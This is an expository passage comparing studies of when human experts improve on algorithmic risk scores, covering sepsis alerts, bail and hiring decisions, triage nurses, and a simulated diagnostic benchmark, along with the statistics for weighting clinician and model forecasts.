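Whether an override helps also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a missed case of sepsis does as much harm as five unnecessary work-ups. A doctor who investigates patients with low scores then does more good than harm if more than one in six of them has sepsis. When she dismisses alerts, she has to be right more than five times in six, or 83 percent of the time. The Johns Hopkins clinicians' 87 percent would be just above that threshold. If a missed case were as bad as ten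 work-ups, the threshold would be 91 percent and they would fall short.

### Testing whether an expert knows something the model doesn't

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test of whether experts add anything to the recorded data. Call the outcome Y, the recorded data X and the expert's judgment H. If the expert adds nothing, then:

P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

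This means that among patients with identical records, those the doctor worries about do no worse than the rest. In statistical terms, the outcome Y is independent of the doctor's judgment H given the record X. If the equation fails, the doctor's judgment contains information that no model trained on X alone can reproduce.

Even an expert who predicts badly can pass this test. A doctor might notice that a patient looks gray, which nobody records, but reduce everything she observes to "good sign" or "bad sign." A model that weighs each laboratory value precisely could easily be more accurate than she is, but it would still have no information about the patient's color.

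Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, seen at three hospitals' emergency departments between 2014 and 2018. X was the nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin, to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23. H was the emergency physician's decision to hospitalize the patient or send them home. Y was whether the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to the hospital within 30 days.

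The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the score. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

| Who goes into the hospital | Share hospitalized | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
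| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The score looks better than the physicians on accuracy, but accuracy gives equal weight to a dangerous discharge and an unnecessary night in the hospital. Hospitalizing only patients with a score above 2 would have cut admissions by about 15 percent, but it would have sent home around 30 more patients who went on to have a bad outcome.

The researchers tested whether the physicians used information missing from the score by matching patients into pairs with the same values on all nine inputs, then swapping the decisions within each pair. If the decisions carried no extra information, a swap should remove errors as often as it adds them. In 956 of 1,000 pairs, the swap made no difference because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. It added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. If each of those 44 swaps had been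 equally likely to add or remove errors, a split at least this favorable to the physicians would occur about once in 18 billion tries.

The physicians therefore seem to have used information that the nine inputs leave out. They may have considered, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. But many health records list a patient's drugs, so a model given the whole record might have captured much of what the physicians knew.

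The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but here it might. A specialist may perform a procedure on a hospitalized patient whose bleeding would have stopped without it. At home, the same patient would have recovered and counted as a good outcome. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't consider such effects, though they point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually chose the procedures.

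This problem is worse for sepsis because clinicians' orders help determine which patients are labeled as having it. Even if clinicians had picked patients at random, their suspicion would appear to add information.

Death or transfer to intensive care is a better outcome, and the Toronto ward comparison allows a rough version of the test. Among patients the neural network rated low-risk, those the clinicians flagged were about seven times as likely as the others to die or need intensive care. Among patients it rated high-risk, flagged patients were 1.7 times as likely. The clinicians' opinions thus distinguished between patients the network had grouped together. However, the groups were broad, and the clinicians may have flagged patients whose scores were just below the network's threshold. A clinician's worry can also lead to a transfer.

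A hospital could run a narrower test by comparing patients with the same model score and checking whether those who worried the nurse did worse. This would show whether its clinicians add anything to the model it has, which is more useful to the hospital than knowing whether they could add something to any model.

### How much weight a less accurate forecast deserves

Suppose a clinician and a model each estimate a patient's risk, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let m be the typical size of the model's errors (their standard deviation), c the typical size of the clinician's, and r the correlation between the two. If a hospital averages the two estimates, it gets the smallest error by giving the clinician's a weight of:

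w = (m² − r·m·c) / (m² + c² − 2r·m·c)

The model's estimate gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. Take a clinician whose errors are half again as large as the model's, so that m = 1 and c = 1.5. With a correlation of 0.2, the weight is:

(1 − 0.3) / (1 + 2.25 − 0.6) ≈ 0.26

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the clinician | Error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
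| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the clinician's estimate should get about a quarter of the weight even though it is clearly less accurate than the model's, and combining the two makes the error 10 percent smaller than using the model alone. At a correlation of 0.67, which is m divided by c, her estimate adds nothing. Correlations tend to be high when the clinician and the model rely on the same measurements.

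An override gives the clinician's estimate a weight of 1. In this example, a doctor who always replaced the model's estimate with her own would raise the error from 1 to 1.5, even though her opinion is useful. The hospital would do better to treat her opinion as another input, for instance by lowering the alert threshold for patients who worry the nurse. In the Rothman Index study, combining the interns' predictions with the index gave a higher AUROC than either alone, which suggests that their errors only partly overlapped.

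### Judges who overruled bail recommendations

Judges face a similar choice when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The score predicts misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

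A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Defendants came before judges more or less at random, so the researchers could make this estimate from the results of judges with different release rates.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

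The more accurate judges had about as many years of experience as the rest, and they overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy mainly to how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

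The less accurate judges also put too much weight on some recorded facts, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant was charged with committing a serious violent offense while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. A doctor who has just missed a case of sepsis might overreact in the same way, but a study of judges can't show whether doctors do.

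These results don't justify letting only a hospital's best 10 percent of clinicians overrule alerts, because those clinicians could be hard to identify. A hospital would need records of roughly 100 disagreements to distinguish a clinician who is right in 60 percent of them from one who is right in half. The San Diego nurses each received fewer than two sepsis alerts a month, so reaching 100 would take more than four years even if a nurse disagreed with every alert.

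The research on medical decisions that Angelova and colleagues also summarize is less one-sided. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2022 study of heart attack testing by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, among other works, for the view that most decision-makers may do better by strictly following an algorithm.

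### Managers who made exceptions to a hiring test

Managers who hired against a test's recommendations also got worse results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, for example, counted as an exception.

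An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring*, which covers 131 locations, reports that new workers stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer after the firms introduced the test. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know more.

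The study compares managers with one another, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who makes many exceptions may also be harder to work for. Firms want more from workers than time in the job, and a manager might knowingly hire someone who works faster but leaves sooner. The researchers looked for this trade-off and found it an unlikely explanation.

Hiring managers, unlike judges and doctors, see people mainly in interviews, where applicants try to make a good impression. A septic patient has no similar reason to mislead a nurse, so bedside impressions may be more reliable.

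### Triage nurses and hospital admissions

Over two months in 2024, Nover and colleagues asked 574 triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would need admission. A model trained on past visits predicted admission for the same 46,912 visits. The table shows the model's results at a threshold of 30 percent.

| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
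| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The accuracy figures make both the nurses and the model look better than they were. The nurses' results imply that about 20 percent of patients were admitted, so predicting that no one would be admitted would have been right about 80 percent of the time. Sensitivity and PPV show the model's advantage more clearly. Nurses may do better elsewhere. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, 2025) reports 85.8 percent accuracy at a community hospital, although the patients there may have been easier to predict.

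Adding the nurses' predictions to the model didn't improve accuracy, which was 86.2 percent for the combination and 86.7 percent for the model alone at a threshold of 50 percent. Nover and colleagues conclude that the nurses' predictions added no value, but their method could easily have missed a benefit. They combined the two by vote and predicted admission only if more than half of the votes supported it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission. A nurse could then cancel the model's prediction of an admission but could never add one that the model had missed. A better test would be whether patients with the same predicted risk were admitted more often when the nurse had predicted admission.

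The nurses' yes-or-no answers may have added little because their judgment was already in the model's data. The model's inputs included triage notes and the Emergency Severity Index, a score from 1 to 5 for how urgently a patient needs care. The index was one of the model's three strongest single predictors, along with age and medical history.

A bed-planning tool can reasonably use nurses' judgment in this way, because the bed manager needs to know which patients will probably stay, whether the prediction comes from a laboratory result or a nurse's opinion. A sepsis alert is much less useful if it tells the nurse what she already thinks.

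### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outperformed physicians by a much wider margin in a study published in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates a panel of clinical experts and decides step by step what to ask the patient and which tests to order, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, introduced the benchmark, which uses simulated encounters where a physician or an AI system reaches a diagnosis through repeated questions and tests.

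EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the share of cases in which each found the expected diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The study compares diagnoses in simulated cases and doesn't measure overrides, because the physicians worked without a recommendation to accept or reject. But if the percentages for the system and the physicians apply to the same cases, they limit how well overrides could have worked. The system was wrong in 17 percent of the very hard cases, so the physicians could have been right where it was wrong in at most 17 percent. Even then, the system would have been right where they were wrong in 64 percent. Of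 the cases in which only one of them was right, the physicians would therefore have been right in at most 17 out of 81, or 21 percent. For the more typical cases, the limit is 27 percent.

A physician could still have improved on the system by overruling it only in a few well-chosen cases, but would have made many more errors by overruling it at every disagreement.

Physicians had no patient to look at in these cases, so they lost the main advantage they had in the Minneapolis sepsis study. They also had no specialists to consult. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system while physicians evaluate them independently. This comparison will be fairer because the physicians can use what they see and hear.

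MAI-DxO also differs from a sepsis score in that it can request tests itself, whereas a sepsis score has no lactate result until someone orders the test. Such a system could help patients whose sepsis nobody suspects, as long as it requests the right tests without ordering them for everyone.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Overrides worked better at a child maltreatment hotline, where the staff who take calls use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. After the hotline introduced the score, their decisions moved closer to its recommendations. But a software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and the staff were less likely to follow those.

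The screeners had heard the caller's account, which the fault in the calculation couldn't affect, so their errors probably had little correlation with the errors the fault introduced. The case is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but it doesn't show that they would improve on a correctly calculated score, which the judges in the bail study mostly failed to do.

If a very sick patient's laboratory results did not reach the model, a nurse who had read them might notice that the sepsis score was strangely low.

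### Comparing the settings

The table rates each setting on five features that could affect whether an expert's judgment helps. The ratings are rough judgments. "Inputs independent" means the model's inputs don't depend on the judgment of the expert who might overrule it.

| Setting | Label close to target | Stable data | Information only the expert has | Inputs independent | Prompt feedback | Did the expert's judgment help? |
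|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts (ESM v1) | No | No | Much | No | Yes, but treatment obscures it | Probably, for sepsis already present |
| Digestive bleeding | Fairly | Fairly | Some | Mostly | Within weeks | Yes, it added information |
| Child maltreatment calls | No | No, because of a fault | Some | Mostly | Slow | Yes, when scores were wrong |
| Bail | Fairly | Fairly | Some | Mostly | Slow, and none for people detained | No, for 90% of judges |
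| Hiring | Partly | Fairly | Some | Yes | Slow, and none for people not hired | No, on average |
| Hospital admission | Yes | Fairly | Little | No | Within hours | No, but the test was weak |
| Simulated diagnosis | Yes | Yes | None | Mostly | None | Not tested |

Experts should have more to correct when a model is trained to predict something far from the outcome that matters. That fits the Epic model, which improved after Epic replaced billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis, among other changes. But experts don't always make the correction. Doctors in the care management program could have made up for the model's use of cost as its label, but they barely did so. The hiring managers also had room to correct, since time in the job is only a partial measure of a good worker, but their exceptions led to worse hires.

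The label can also change how good the experts appear. Managers were scored on how long workers stayed, which they may not have been trying to maximize, while sepsis labels tend to favor the clinicians who order the treatment. Some of the difference between managers and clinicians could therefore come from how researchers scored them.

Data stability alone can't explain why clinicians had an advantage in some settings and not others. Unstable data did give them an advantage at Michigan in the spring of 2020, when nurses noticed the flood of sepsis alerts. But ESM v1 had already done poorly there before the pandemic, and Duke's Sepsis Watch remained accurate in Ohio during it.

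The sepsis results best fit the idea that experts do better when they have information the model lacks. The Minneapolis physicians, who could examine their patients, outperformed every score tested against them, while the Maastricht physicians, who had only the records, did worse than a model at predicting death. The Stockholm ambulance crews are an exception, since they saw their patients but still did worse than NEWS2. The bail study suggests why having more information isn't enough, since most judges also had information that the algorithm lacked but used it badly. Extra information helps only if it is relevant and the expert gives it about the right weight.

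Inputs that depend on the expert can have opposite effects. Antibiotic orders made ESM v1 look more accurate, but its alerts gave the doctors who had placed those orders little new information. At Mount Sinai, the nurses' severity scores and notes probably helped the model outperform the nurses. In both cases, the expert and the model are likely to share errors, so averaging their predictions helps less. ESM v2 relies less on orders, so its agreement with a clinician should be more informative than ESM v1's was.

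Prompt feedback should help experts learn which impressions to trust. Nurses at the Mayo Clinic could see within a day whether a patient had become worse, and those with more than a year of experience were right about deterioration more often than newer nurses. The judges' accuracy was not linked to experience, perhaps because they learned little about the people they detained. But the triage nurses at Mount Sinai did worse than the model even though the outcome there is known within hours. A nurse might rarely learn whether she was right if the decision comes after she has moved on to other patients.

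The settings differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Minneapolis and Maastricht, for example, differed in the physicians' access to patients but also in the outcome, the model and the kind of patient. A hospital could isolate the effect of bedside information by asking one group of physicians to rate patients from the record alone and another to rate the same patients after examining them. The model and the outcome would be the same for both groups, so any difference in how much their ratings improved the score's predictions would come mainly from what the second group saw and heard.
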